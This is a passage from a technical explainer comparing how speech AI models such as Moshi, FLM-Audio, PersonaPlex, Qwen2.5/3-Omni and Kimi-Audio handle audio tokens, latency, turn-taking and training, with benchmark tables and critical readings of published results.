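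$$z_s = \mathrm{Backbone}(x_1, \dots, x_s), \qquad x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{17} E_k[V_{s-1,k}]$$

and the depth transformer gives the probabilities for Moshi's audio tokens, which are streams 2 to 9:

$$P(V_{s,k}) \approx \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Depth}(z_s, V_{s,1}, \dots, V_{s,k-1})\big)$$

Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities. The linear layer replaces the depth transformer for the text token (stream 1).

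Moshi generates nine tokens per step, or 112.5 a second, of which 100 are audio and 12.5 are text. It also receives 100 audio tokens a second from the user. The backbone handles all of these in 12.5 steps a second, so five minutes of conversation takes 3,750 steps. If the backbone processed one token per step, a single audio stream would take 30,000 steps for the same five minutes.

The depth transformer is necessary at this speed. When the model predicted the eight audio tokens independently of each other, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) was 135.4, compared with 36.8 with the depth transformer. Independent prediction did nearly as well when each codebook ran one step behind the previous one, but those delays add up to a latency of 640 milliseconds.

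### Where the 160 milliseconds come from

Mimi can't encode a frame until the frame is complete, which takes 80 milliseconds. Moshi also generates each frame's acoustic tokens one step after its semantic token, so that the backbone has processed the semantic token before it helps generate the acoustic ones. This adds another 80 milliseconds, for a theoretical latency of 160 milliseconds. Kyutai gives a practical latency of 200 milliseconds, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) links to an L4, a single data-centre graphics card.

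Removing the one-step delay would have halved Moshi's theoretical latency. To test the effect, Kyutai had a text model score transcripts of the generated speech, with lower scores meaning more plausible language. The score was 4.36 with no delay, 4.12 with one step and 4.09 with two, so most of the benefit came from the first step. Kyutai pre-trained Moshi with a two-step delay and later settled on one.

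The 160 and 200 milliseconds describe how soon an incoming sound can affect what Moshi says. They aren't response latencies in the usual sense, because Moshi may stay silent for longer or start before the user has finished. Comparing them with OpenAI's average of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that Moshi answers faster.

### Two streams in place of a turn detector

Moshi needs no turn detector because it receives a new frame every 80 milliseconds and produces one in return, whether or not anyone is speaking. To stay silent, it outputs audio tokens that decode to a nearly silent waveform and fills the text stream with a padding token.

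When the traveller says "um" while asking about the last train, Moshi receives eight tokens per frame encoding that sound and has to predict its own next frame. If people in its training data usually waited at such moments, it should be likely to predict silence. If the traveller cuts in later, while Moshi is talking, the new words go into the same sum that determines Moshi's next 80 milliseconds of speech, so it can stop mid-word. Overlapping speech needs no special treatment because the two voices have separate streams. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that such overlap makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time.

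During training the model learns to predict both speakers. In use, the software discards its predictions for the user and feeds in the user's real audio. So whatever Moshi knows about turn-taking comes from recorded conversations, and Kyutai had a hard time finding suitable ones. The training ran in four stages:

1. Moshi first trained on 7 million hours of mostly English audio, with all speakers mixed into one stream. Half of the training batches were text only, to preserve Helium's knowledge.
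2. Software then worked out who was speaking when in those recordings and split them into two streams. The result was artificial, with no overlap and with perfect silence whenever a speaker wasn't talking.
3. The third stage used Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of phone calls with each caller on a separate channel.
4. The last stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant.

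Fisher is less than 1/3,000 the size of the first dataset, but the Fisher stage is the only one that uses real conversations recorded on two channels. In the last stage, Kyutai also mixed a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's voice into the user's stream. Because Moshi always listens, it will pick up its own voice from the loudspeaker and has to learn not to react to it.

Working without a detector makes Moshi's timing flexible, but not necessarily good. As noted earlier, it tends to talk in pauses. *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (2025) reports that it also sometimes stayed silent when it should have answered a question. By contrast, a turn-based system gets a definite signal that an answer is due.

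Kyutai also measured how often Moshi copies the other speaker's voice, a problem seen in GPT-4o. In the synthetic conversations, Moshi's side always had one actor's voice, while the user's voice varied. Kyutai then generated 100 hours of dialogue and used a speaker-recognition model to compare each of Moshi's segments with samples of the two voices. Without a classifier to block wrong voices, 98.7% of segments were closer to Moshi's own voice and 1.3% to the other speaker's. The 1.3% may include errors by the speaker-recognition model, so it's best read as an upper estimate of how often Moshi used the wrong voice.

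### What the text stream adds

Moshi generates the text of each word at about the moment it begins to say it. Kyutai calls this the inner monologue. English speech needs only three or four text tokens a second, and the text stream has 12.5 places a second, so about 65% of the tokens are padding. To build the training data, the researchers transcribed the recordings with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, and used its timestamps to align each word with the audio. A second special token marks the end of the padding just before a new word. Forcing that token makes Moshi start speaking immediately.

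There is no text stream for the user. Producing one in real time would have required a separate recogniser, which Kyutai wanted to avoid.

The text stream improved the generated speech more than any other design choice that Kyutai tested. With it, the plausibility score of the transcripts went from 3.65 to 2.77 (lower is better), and their average length rose from 602 characters to 1,920. Length matters because weak speech models tend to trail off into silence. The researchers also asked Moshi three sets of factual questions aloud and gave Helium the same questions in writing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

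| Questions | Moshi without text stream | Moshi | Helium, in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2 | 26.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama Questions | 21.0 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| TriviaQA | 7.3 | 22.8 | 56.4 |

Accuracy roughly tripled on all three, with only one more token to generate per step. A plausible reason is that the backbone learned its facts as text, and the text stream lets it use them in that form before producing sound. Moshi can start speaking before the sentence is finished, unlike earlier models that wrote out a whole answer and then read it aloud.

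Changing the timing of the text stream also lets the same architecture do speech recognition or speech synthesis. Kyutai trained one version with the text two seconds behind the audio, which transcribes speech live with a word error rate of 5.7%. Another version, with the text two seconds ahead, is a text-to-speech system. Kyutai used a system of this type to voice the synthetic conversations in Moshi's training data.

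### Knowledge lost, and conversations that fall apart

Moshi lost accuracy in becoming a speech model. As the last column of the table shows, it answered fewer than half as many TriviaQA questions correctly as Helium. Défossez and colleagues examined the errors and found that Moshi did poorly on questions of several sentences and on quiz-style phrasing, neither of which occurred in its conversational training data. On MMLU, a written exam covering many school and university subjects, the score fell only from 54.3 to 49.7. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights, and that Moshi had trouble retrieving it when the question was spoken.

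Even these results somewhat overstate Moshi's ability, because in the spoken tests the researchers inserted the end-of-padding token after each question, so Moshi could not miss its turn to speak. *FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two scores for Moshi on Llama Questions, 62.3% from Kyutai's evaluation and 43.7% from another, and notes that the settings may have differed.

*MoshiRAG* (2026), a follow-up from Kyutai, gives a more general reason for speech models' weak factual knowledge: far fewer words are available for training as speech than as text. A bigger backbone would help, but running it in real time would take a great deal of compute, because Moshi has to complete a full pass through its backbone every 80 milliseconds throughout the conversation.

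In Kyutai's tests, Moshi could produce dialogue with natural timing or coherent language, but not quite both at once. Because the model can generate both speakers, Kyutai had it continue phone calls from Fisher and compared its dialogue with the real calls. The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0.8, the language was more predictable than in the real calls, with a perplexity of 41.9 against 59.6, but the timing was stilted, with 1.2 seconds of overlap per minute instead of 3.3 and 12.5 seconds of gaps between speakers instead of 4.2. At 1.0, the overlaps and gaps were close to those in the real calls, but perplexity rose to 79.3.

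Moshi has a more serious fault in long conversations. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played Moshi 40 recordings of human speech for up to an hour each. In every run, it eventually fell silent for at least two minutes and produced gibberish, and in 65% of runs it got stuck repeating phrases.

The researchers traced most of this to Moshi's memory. A transformer stores intermediate results for each step so that later steps can refer back to them. Moshi keeps the latest 3,000 steps, which is four minutes, and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. Unlike a turn-based model, it uses up steps even when nobody is speaking. In Kyutai's published fine-tuning code, every training example starts with an empty memory, so during training the model can always refer to a first entry computed with nothing before it. In real use, Moshi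 discards that entry after four minutes.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Kim and colleagues varied the size of the memory window in Moshi and in a model derived from it, the onset of gibberish shifted in proportion, to about 2.7 times the window's length. When they permanently kept only the first entry from the start of the conversation, gibberish disappeared in all their runs. Keeping a different early entry instead didn't reliably work. When they also discouraged the use of recent words, repetition fell to zero too, and long silences fell to 7.5% of runs. None of this required retraining. The collapse is therefore mostly a side effect of how Moshi manages its memory, not an inherent flaw of full-duplex models. Three other full-duplex models that keep the whole conversation had other problems, though, and one ran out of room after about five minutes.

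### FLM-Audio: whole sentences in the text stream

FLM-Audio, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, changes Moshi's text stream but keeps most of the rest. It also uses Mimi and a depth transformer, and it adds up the vectors of all the streams in the same way. Its backbone comes from a 7-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen family, and it speaks English and Chinese.

Yao and colleagues argue that Moshi's text stream damages its language model, Helium, because Helium learned from continuous text and then had to produce words scattered among padding tokens. Their model, FLM-Audio, writes each sentence without interruption, starting about two steps ahead of the speech, and then fills the stream with a waiting token until the speech catches up. The training data only needs a timestamp for each sentence. The drawback is that the text and audio no longer match at each step,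 since the model may be writing the end of a sentence while it pronounces the beginning. To prepare the model for this, they trained it on some examples where text comes before audio and others where it comes after.

Their best evidence is a small controlled experiment in which they trained two versions of the model on the same 5% of their data. The version with whole sentences had a speech recognition error rate of 18.2%, against 22.3% for the version with word-by-word alignment, and scored 61.6% against 58.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. These gains are modest and come from a short training run, but both are in the direction the argument predicts.

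The direct comparison with Moshi is harder to interpret. An intermediate version of FLM-Audio, trained on about 1 million hours of audio compared with Moshi's 7 million, had a recognition error rate of 3.2% on a standard English test, against 5.7% for Moshi's recogniser variant. On Llama Questions it scored 56.3%, between the two published results for Moshi. FLM-Audio also started from a different language model, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the text stream alone.

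### PersonaPlex: the same network with different training

NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, released in January 2026, keeps Moshi's architecture. In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) started from Moshi's weights and aimed to add a choice of voice and role, which customer-service companies would want. Before the conversation begins, they place a short voice sample in the model's own audio stream, then a written description of its role in its text stream. The model then speaks in that voice and role. The voice sample works much like the one in GPT-4o's system message.

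The version in the paper trained on 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation, which took six hours on eight graphics cards. Roy and colleagues then compared it with other systems. GPT-4o graded how well each system followed its role in customer-service scenarios, and human listeners rated how natural the dialogue sounded. All scores are out of 5.

| System | Following a role | Naturalness, general questions | Naturalness, customer service |
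|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 4.48 | 3.90 | 3.59 |
| Gemini Live | 4.73 | 3.72 | 3.22 |
| Moshi | 1.75 | 3.11 | 2.83 |

The increase from 1.75 to 4.48 is strong evidence that Moshi's poor performance as an assistant came mainly from its training, since the network is the same. Training on only a quarter of the new data still gave a score of 4.20. The comparison with Gemini Live is less conclusive because the margins of error for naturalness on general questions overlap, and NVIDIA designed the customer-service test itself, although it kept the test scenarios out of the training data.

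The model NVIDIA released to the public, unlike the one in these tests, was also trained on 1,217 hours of real phone calls from Fisher. It produced backchannels more often and spoke less often in pauses. According to NVIDIA, the synthetic conversations taught PersonaPlex to follow instructions and the real calls taught it how people talk. But PersonaPlex inherited Moshi's memory problem, and all of its hour-long runs in the tests by Kim and colleagues ended in gibberish.

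Neither model does much to improve factual knowledge. *MoshiRAG* uses the small full-duplex model to run the conversation and recognise questions that need outside knowledge. The system then retrieves information from a more powerful source in the background while the conversation continues. This delegation avoids the 80-millisecond limit because the slow work happens outside the backbone. Other groups have also built on Moshi. *MultiTalk* (2026) trains it for long bilingual conversations among several people, and *Integrating Facial Generation into Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) adds tokens that animate a face in time with the speech.

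## Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio: two open designs of 2025

Moshi can listen continuously only if its backbone finishes a step every 80 milliseconds, which limits how large the backbone can be. Two Chinese models released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (March) and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio (April), drop this requirement and answer only after the user finishes a turn. Both are built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 text models, have about 7 billion parameters in their language model, and write text as they speak. They differ in how they represent the user's voice and how they turn their text into speech.

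### Qwen2.5-Omni: hearing in two-second blocks

Qwen2.5-Omni accepts text, images, video and sound, and replies in text and speech. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how the model processes incoming sound. Software first converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 128 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder derived from Whisper then compresses the chart into one vector for every 40 milliseconds, or 25 a second. These vectors are continuous, so the input side has no codebook.

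An ordinary encoder of this type relates every moment of a recording to every other moment, including later ones, so it can't start until the recording is complete. The Qwen team restricted it to relating moments within the same two-second block. The encoder can therefore finish a block and pass it to the language model for processing while the user is still talking. When the user stops, only the last block is left to process. But the encoder can't relate sounds on either side of a block boundary, although the language model later has access to both.

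The language model also needs information about when each sound occurred. Many transformers mark a vector's position by rotating pairs of its numbers through an angle that grows with the position, so that a comparison of two vectors depends on the distance between their positions. Qwen2.5-Omni's version is TMRoPE, short for time-aligned multimodal rotary position embedding. It splits the position into time, height and width, and one step of time lasts 40 milliseconds. Sound and video from 1.2 seconds into a clip both get time position 30, whatever the video's frame rate. The clip enters the model in two-second portions, with each portion's video frames before its sound.

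In a conversation without video, TMRoPE does little more than number the audio vectors in order. It is useful for matching sound with pictures, so we can infer little from it about how well the model handles speech alone.

### Why the Talker needs more than text

The audio vectors go to the Thinker, a transformer that generates the reply as text, one token at a time. Another transformer, the Talker, produces the speech tokens. It receives each text token along with the Thinker's corresponding hidden state, and it shares the Thinker's record of the earlier conversation.

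The hidden state mainly helps the Talker choose a tone, because speech has to start before the Thinker has finished the sentence. Suppose the reply to the traveller's question about the last train begins with "Oh". It could continue "you've just missed it" or "you have plenty of time", and a good speaker would pronounce the "Oh" differently in each case. That word alone isn't enough to determine the right tone. The Thinker uses its hidden state to predict the next words, and the state also depends on how the traveller sounded, so it can contain hints about how the sentence will continue.

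The Talker receives the text token for pronunciation. According to the Qwen team, the hidden states mainly encode meaning, so two words with similar meanings can have similar states even if they sound nothing alike. A Talker using only the hidden state might say "railway" where the Thinker had written "train". The team gives both points as reasons for the design but doesn't test a Talker without one of the inputs.

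The Talker learned to speak by continuing spoken dialogues. Its training data doesn't need timestamps for individual words, which Moshi's text stream depends on. The team then generated good and bad spoken versions of the same replies, ranked them by word errors and misplaced pauses, and trained the Talker to prefer the good ones. The word error rate of its speech fell from 7.97% to 6.54% on a deliberately difficult reading test.

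### How the sliding-window decoder streams sound

The Talker's codec has only one codebook, so each token leaves out much of the detail of the sound, and the decoder has to supply it. Qwen2.5-Omni's decoder uses flow matching, a way of turning random noise into realistic data in small steps. In a common form, training mixes a real spectrogram $m$ with noise $\epsilon$ and teaches a network $v$ the direction from one to the other, given the speech tokens $a$:

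$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,m, \qquad v(x_t, t, a) \approx m - \epsilon$$

To generate speech, the decoder starts from pure noise at $t = 0$ and follows the predicted direction until $t = 1$, where it has a spectrogram that fits the tokens. Another network, the vocoder, then converts the spectrogram into a waveform. This takes more computation than an ordinary codec decoder because the flow-matching network usually runs several times for each stretch of speech.

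The decoder could produce the smoothest speech if it had all the reply's tokens at once, but the user would then have to wait for the whole reply. The Qwen team therefore groups the tokens into blocks. While the decoder works on one block, it can use that block, the two before it and the one after it, so the first sound can start once the Talker has filled two blocks. The decoder uses the later block because speech continues across block boundaries, and without it the joins would tend to be audible.

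### Kimi-Audio: two descriptions of the same sound

The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) explains that Kimi-Audio represents the user's speech in two ways. One is a sequence of discrete semantic tokens, 12.5 per second, from a single codebook. Moonshot took the tokenizer from GLM-4-Voice, an earlier open speech model. The tokenizer is a Whisper encoder with a built-in quantizer, trained for speech recognition, so the tokens mostly preserve the information needed for a transcript.

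The other version consists of continuous features from Whisper large-v3. These arrive at 50 vectors a second, and an adaptor reduces them to 12.5. The model then adds the two versions together. If $d_i$ is the discrete token for the $i$-th stretch of 80 milliseconds, $E$ the table of token vectors and $c_i$ the continuous vector, the language model receives

$$x_i = E[d_i] + c_i$$

Because this is a sum, the continuous features don't lengthen the sequence. Kimi-Audio takes in half as many vectors per second as Qwen2.5-Omni.

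Moonshot chose discrete tokens because they are efficient and focus on meaning, and continuous features because they keep the acoustic detail that the tokens lose. Kimi-Audio also uses the same discrete tokens for its speech output, so it can train on unlabelled recordings by predicting the next token. Lu and colleagues point out that SALMONN-omni, which uses continuous vectors throughout, lacks this advantage.

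### No ablation of the hybrid input

Moonshot's report doesn't include an ablation of the hybrid input, which would train the same model without one of the inputs and measure how much performance drops. The case for the hybrid input therefore rests on the argument above and on comparisons between different models.

The most relevant comparison is with GLM-4-Voice, which uses the same discrete tokens but no continuous features. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, Kimi-Audio scored 73.3% for everyday sounds and 60.7% for speech, while GLM-4-Voice scored 43.5% and 32.4%. The gap is consistent with continuous features helping with sounds that a transcript leaves out. It could also come from differences in the underlying language models and training data, since Kimi-Audio was trained on many sound-recognition tasks.

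In Moonshot's tests, Kimi-Audio beat Qwen2.5-Omni, which has only continuous input, by six or seven points on MMAU's sound and speech questions but was slightly behind on music. It had much larger leads on two other tests, scoring 93.9% against 69.9% at recognising human noises such as coughs, and 65.3% against 43.3% at recognising places from their background sound. Moonshot had fine-tuned Kimi-Audio with four passes over data from the same two collections as these tests, so the large leads probably come more from that training than from the form of the input.

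The speech recognition results have a similar problem. On clean recordings of read English, Moonshot measured a word error rate of 1.28% for Kimi-Audio and 2.37% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Alibaba reported 1.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni on the same test set, so about half of the difference could come from how each company ran the test. The hybrid input is still a reasonable choice, but these results don't show what effect it has.

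### Shared layers with two output heads

Kimi-Audio has a single language model instead of a Thinker and a Talker. The sums go through a stack of shared transformer layers, which process text and audio together. The network then splits into two heads, each with its own transformer layers. One head predicts the next text token and the other predicts the next audio token. Moonshot copied the weights of the shared layers and the text head from Qwen2.5, so the model began with a text model's knowledge. The audio head started from random values and was trained from scratch.

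At each step of a spoken reply, the model produces one text token and one audio token, and the vectors of both become input for the next step. Speech needs more tokens than the text it expresses, so the text gets ahead of the audio, and blanks fill the rest of the text sequence. The audio head then mostly generates speech for words that the text head has already produced.

The start of a reply was difficult because the model had to generate a word and the start of its audio in the same step. Moonshot solved this by putting six blank tokens at the front of the audio sequence. Six tokens correspond to 480 milliseconds of speech, but the user waits only as long as the model takes to run six steps, which can be much shorter. Moonshot chose six in preliminary experiments as a compromise between quality and speed.

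Plain text received half of the weight in Kimi-Audio's pre-training, the same share as in Moshi's first training stage. The rest was split among audio alone, transcription, reading aloud and sequences that switch between speech and text. The model trained on 585 billion audio tokens, taken from about 13 million hours of recordings, and the same number of text tokens.

### A detokenizer that looks four tokens ahead

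Kimi-Audio's detokenizer also uses flow matching followed by a vocoder. It generates audio in chunks, for example of one second each, and for each new chunk it can use all the earlier chunks and their generated spectrograms. Of the earlier blocks, Qwen2.5-Omni's decoder can use only the last two.

Even with all this history, Moonshot found breaks in the sound where chunks met, because the detokenizer couldn't take into account what came next. Moonshot's remedy, which needs no extra training, is to give the detokenizer the first few tokens of the next chunk as well. The detokenizer makes a spectrogram for everything and keeps only the part that belongs to the current chunk. Four extra tokens, for example, cover 320 milliseconds of audio at 12.5 tokens a second. The first chunk is delayed by the time it takes to generate these extra tokens, but later chunks aren't delayed as long as the model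 generates speech faster than it plays.

Much of Kimi-Audio's voice comes from its detokenizer, which Moonshot trained on about a million hours of varied speech and then fine-tuned on studio recordings of a single voice actor. The actor recorded more than 20 styles and emotions at five levels of intensity. All the assistant's replies in the conversation data also use this actor's voice, partly synthesised.

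### One five-second question through both models

Suppose the traveller takes five seconds to ask "When does the, um, last train leave?" At 16,000 samples a second, that's 80,000 samples. Qwen2.5-Omni handles the question like this:

1. The software turns the samples into 500 spectrogram columns, and the encoder turns those into 125 vectors.
2. The vectors come in blocks of 50, 50 and 25, for two, two and one seconds of sound. The Thinker can process the first 100 while the traveller is still talking.
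3. Software outside the model has to establish that the question is over. The Thinker then processes the last 25 vectors and writes its first text token, "Oh".
4. The Talker receives this token with the Thinker's hidden state and begins to generate speech tokens. Meanwhile the Thinker continues the sentence.
5. When the Talker has filled two blocks, the decoder converts the first of them into sound.

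In Kimi-Audio, most of the work starts later:

1. The app streams the traveller's voice to a server, where a turn detector waits for the end.
2. After the detector has decided, the tokenizer converts the recording into 62 or 63 discrete tokens (5 × 12.5 = 62.5). The Whisper encoder produces 250 vectors, which the adaptor reduces to the same number.
3. The server adds the two versions together and combines them with the system prompt and the earlier conversation.
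4. The language model writes "Oh" in its text sequence. Its audio sequence contains six blanks before the first speech token.
5. With one-second chunks, the detokenizer needs 12 or 13 speech tokens plus the four it borrows. The first sound therefore requires 22 or 23 steps of the language model, counting the blanks.

Moshi would also take 62 or 63 backbone steps during these five seconds, but it would produce an output at each step. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio produce nothing until the question is over, then generate the reply as fast as the hardware allows.

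### Spoken against typed instructions

Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much worse Qwen2.5-Omni performs when a user speaks instead of typing. It took questions from several written tests, left out the roughly 10% that didn't suit speech, and converted the rest to audio. For comparison, it gave the written questions to Qwen2-7B, an older text model. The table shows these scores and those of the team's previous audio model.

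| Test | Qwen2-7B, typed | Qwen2-Audio, spoken | Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 69.3 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 78.4 | 38.6 | 61.1 |
| IFEval (instructions about form and length) | 53.3 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 82.3 | 18.4 | 85.4 |
| Math23K (Chinese maths word problems) | 92.3 | 23.0 | 87.1 |
| Math401 (arithmetic) | 75.5 | 20.4 | 62.2 |

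The improvement over Qwen2-Audio is very large. Alibaba also called Qwen2.5-Omni's performance with speech comparable to its performance with text, citing MMLU and GSM8K, the two tests with the best results. On C-Eval, IFEval and Math401, the model was 12 to 17 points behind the typed baseline.

The baseline is also a different model, so the table mixes the effect of speech with the difference between the two models. Published scores allow a rough separation of the two only on GSM8K. On the full written test, the Qwen2.5 text model scored 91.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni 88.7%, so the training that added sound and vision lowered the score by about three points. Qwen2-7B scored 85.7% on the full test and 82.3% on the part that Alibaba converted to speech. If that part was also 3.4 points harder for Qwen2.5-Omni, its typed score there would be about 85.3%, very close to its score with spoken questions.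 Speaking the word problems instead of typing them therefore doesn't seem to lower its score. The same calculation isn't possible for IFEval, where the gap is more worrying for a voice assistant, because Qwen2.5-Omni has no typed score on that test.

Moonshot tested Kimi-Audio only with spoken questions, so its results don't show how much worse the model does than when questions are typed. On VoiceBench, where Moshi scored 29.5, Moonshot measured averages of 76.9 for Kimi-Audio and 72.8 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Alibaba's own measurement for Qwen2.5-Omni was 74.1, close enough to suggest that the two companies ran the test in much the same way. The models answered in text in all these tests, so the scores don't reflect any mistakes made in converting text to speech.

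Moonshot, which makes Kimi-Audio, ran its own comparison with GPT-4o, in which people rated five qualities of spoken replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Kimi-Audio averaged 3.90 and GPT-4o 4.06. Kimi-Audio did better at controlling emotion (4.27 against 4.05) and slightly better at controlling speed, while GPT-4o was well ahead on empathy (3.87 against 3.39) and on speaking in a particular style.

Later Qwen models still answered spoken questions less well than typed ones. In April 2026 the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) acknowledged a "substantial gap" between the two, especially in spoken dialogue. To narrow it, the team took questions that existed in both forms, had the model answer the typed version, and then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken one. Five months later *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) still described spoken questions as harder for the model, although its scores had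 risen a lot. The real-time version scored 88.8 on VoiceBench without a separate reasoning stage, which the team left out to keep the model responsive.

### Qwen3-Omni: a new link and a familiar codec

Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025, six months after Qwen2.5-Omni. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger Thinker with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and a Talker about a tenth of that size. A new audio encoder, trained from scratch on 20 million hours of sound, produces 12.5 vectors a second.

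The Talker no longer receives the Thinker's hidden states for text. It receives the text itself, along with the Thinker's representations of audio and visual input. The team now argues that a text token and its hidden representation contain effectively the same information. Removing the hidden states also lets other software edit the text before the Talker speaks it, for example to add search results or apply a safety filter.

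This contradicts the earlier argument about tone. A word and its hidden state may describe that word equally well, but the hidden state also helps to predict the next word, which was the reason for sending it in March. The new Talker can still respond to a worried voice, because it has the representations of the user's audio, but it has less information when the tone depends on words that the Thinker hasn't written yet. Alibaba published no direct comparison of the two links, so nobody outside the company knows how much the hidden states contributed. The change does show that a model can speak well without them.

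The codec also changed. The Talker now predicts the first of several residual codebooks for each 80-millisecond frame, and a small transformer predicts the others, much as Moshi's depth transformer does. Because the tokens carry more detail, the decoder has less to fill in, so the team replaced flow matching with a light convolutional network. This network can turn each frame into sound immediately because it needs no later tokens.

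Alibaba published Qwen3-Omni's weights but not the encoder that produced the Talker's training tokens. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) identifies it as the encoder of Mimi, Kyutai's codec. The vectors Qwen3-Omni learned for the entries of its 16 codebooks can be predicted from Mimi's first 16 codebooks, and each codebook matches only the corresponding one in Mimi. The vectors could not be predicted from a control codec with the same structure but different weights.

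Chen then tested the Talker itself. A model assigns higher probability to the kind of tokens it trained on, so Chen encoded the same recordings in slightly different ways and compared the probabilities the Talker assigned to each version. The probabilities were clearly higher for the tokens that Kyutai's software produces when its weights are stored at reduced precision. To check the method, Chen trained 13 small models on known tokens and confirmed that the test could tell them apart. Another test, based on the decoder, also pointed to Mimi, but it failed the same kind of check, so Chen didn't count it. These results don't rule out small changes to Mimi's weights.

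Qwen3-Omni appears to use Moshi's codec with twice as many codebooks, which gives 16 codebooks × 11 bits × 12.5 frames a second = 2,200 bits a second. Since Qwen3-Omni takes turns and Moshi doesn't, the codec evidently doesn't determine whether a model takes turns. Chen's method requires the model's weights, so it can't identify the codec of a closed system.

### First-packet latency, in theory and in practice

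The new decoder made it possible to start speaking sooner. First-packet latency is the time until the system has the first piece of sound ready to send. For Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba calculates 234 milliseconds for audio input when the hardware serves a single user:

| Step | One user | Six users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the last piece of input | 72 ms | 100 ms |
| Thinker's first text token | 88 ms | 673 ms |
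| Talker's first speech token | 57 ms | 376 ms |
| Remaining codebooks | 14 ms | 18 ms |
| Decoder | 3 ms | 5 ms |
| Total | 234 ms | 1,172 ms |

The decoder now accounts for a tiny share of the delay, and under load nearly all of it comes from the two large transformers. The total excludes network delay and the wait for a turn detector. With a 500-millisecond silence detector, even a single user would wait more than 700 milliseconds.

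Alibaba didn't time Qwen2.5-Omni's steps in the same way, but *VocalNet-M2* (2025) describes a speech model that made a similar switch, from flow matching to tokens with several codebooks, and cut the time to its first chunk of sound from 725 to 348 milliseconds. That supports the Qwen team's reason for the change.

Qwen3.5-Omni, of April 2026, halved the input rate again, to 6.25 vectors a second. It also replaced TMRoPE's absolute time positions with written timestamps in the input, because the position numbers had become too large and sparse in long videos. On the speaking side, the main change is a method called ARIA, which puts text and speech tokens into a single sequence. In the previous version, the two ran in separate channels, and because text and speech have different rates, the Talker sometimes skipped words or misread numbers. ARIA sets a limit on how far speech can run ahead.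 If a reply has $T$ text tokens and $S$ speech tokens in total, then at every point

$$\frac{S_{\text{so far}}}{T_{\text{so far}}} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

In a reply with 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the Talker can have produced at most 12 speech tokens by the third text token. The redesign has a theoretical latency of 235 milliseconds for the small version and 435 for the large one, so it is no faster than Qwen3-Omni.

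Qwen3.8-Omni, of September 2026, kept this Talker and raised the output from 24,000 to 48,000 samples a second. Its developers also measured the latency of the working service, which was much higher than the theoretical figures for the earlier models. The first sound arrived 0.98 to 1.03 seconds after the end of a spoken question, and about 0.6 seconds of that passed before the first text appeared. The measurement includes the network and the server but not turn detection, because the testers marked the end of each question themselves. The new model may account for part of the difference, but readers should still be wary of comparing one company's theoretical latency with another's measured latency.

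The Qwen team also released software that lets this model hand a task to another system, such as a coding agent, and carry on talking. When the result comes back, the software adds a short spoken notice to the conversation. A user can interrupt the speech without cancelling the task.

### Neither model listens while it speaks

Moonshot states clearly that Kimi-Audio starts processing a turn only after a separate turn detector decides that the user has finished and the server sends a signal. Anything the user says during the reply would have to wait for another round, even if the app stops playback when the user interrupts.

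Qwen2.5-Omni's structure suggests that it does not take in new audio while it replies. In Alibaba's report, "streaming" means encoding the user's speech in blocks and playing the reply before it is complete, neither of which requires simultaneous input and output. The model's training conversations alternate between a complete user message and a complete reply. The Thinker uses one sequence for everything and has no place in it for new audio while generating a reply, whereas Moshi adds the user's latest audio at every step.

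The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which describes a program for running many kinds of speech model, makes a similar distinction. It names MiniCPM-o, PersonaPlex and NVIDIA's Nemotron VoiceChat as examples of full-duplex models. It doesn't name Qwen's models, but the list isn't complete, so this is only weak evidence that they aren't full-duplex.

Alibaba states that the newer Qwen3.5-Omni supports "semantic interruption" by recognising whether a user intends to take the turn. That would let a user cough or say "mhmm" without stopping the reply. Alibaba's report doesn't explain the mechanism, so it is unclear whether the model is still turn-based. A small classifier running alongside a turn-based model could produce the same behaviour.

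The speed test of Qwen3.8-Omni suggests that the model still works in turns. The team had to switch off voice activity detection to run the test, so the service evidently has a turn detector. The model also generated speech about 6.5 times faster than real time, so a ten-second reply was complete about 1.5 seconds after its first sound. A full-duplex model couldn't generate speech that far ahead of playback.

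## What Google has disclosed about Gemini Live, 2024 to early 2026

Google hasn't published a report on Gemini Live's design comparable to those on Moshi or Qwen2.5-Omni. Most of what it has disclosed is in its documentation for outside developers. For part of 2025, Google stated there which of its voice models generated their own speech and which used a text-to-speech system.

### The app and the Live API

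Google launched Gemini Live, the voice mode of its Gemini app, in August 2024. The Live API, the interface for outside programmers, followed in December with the Gemini 2.0 models. The two may run on different models at any given time, so evidence about the API applies to the app only where Google has said they share a model.

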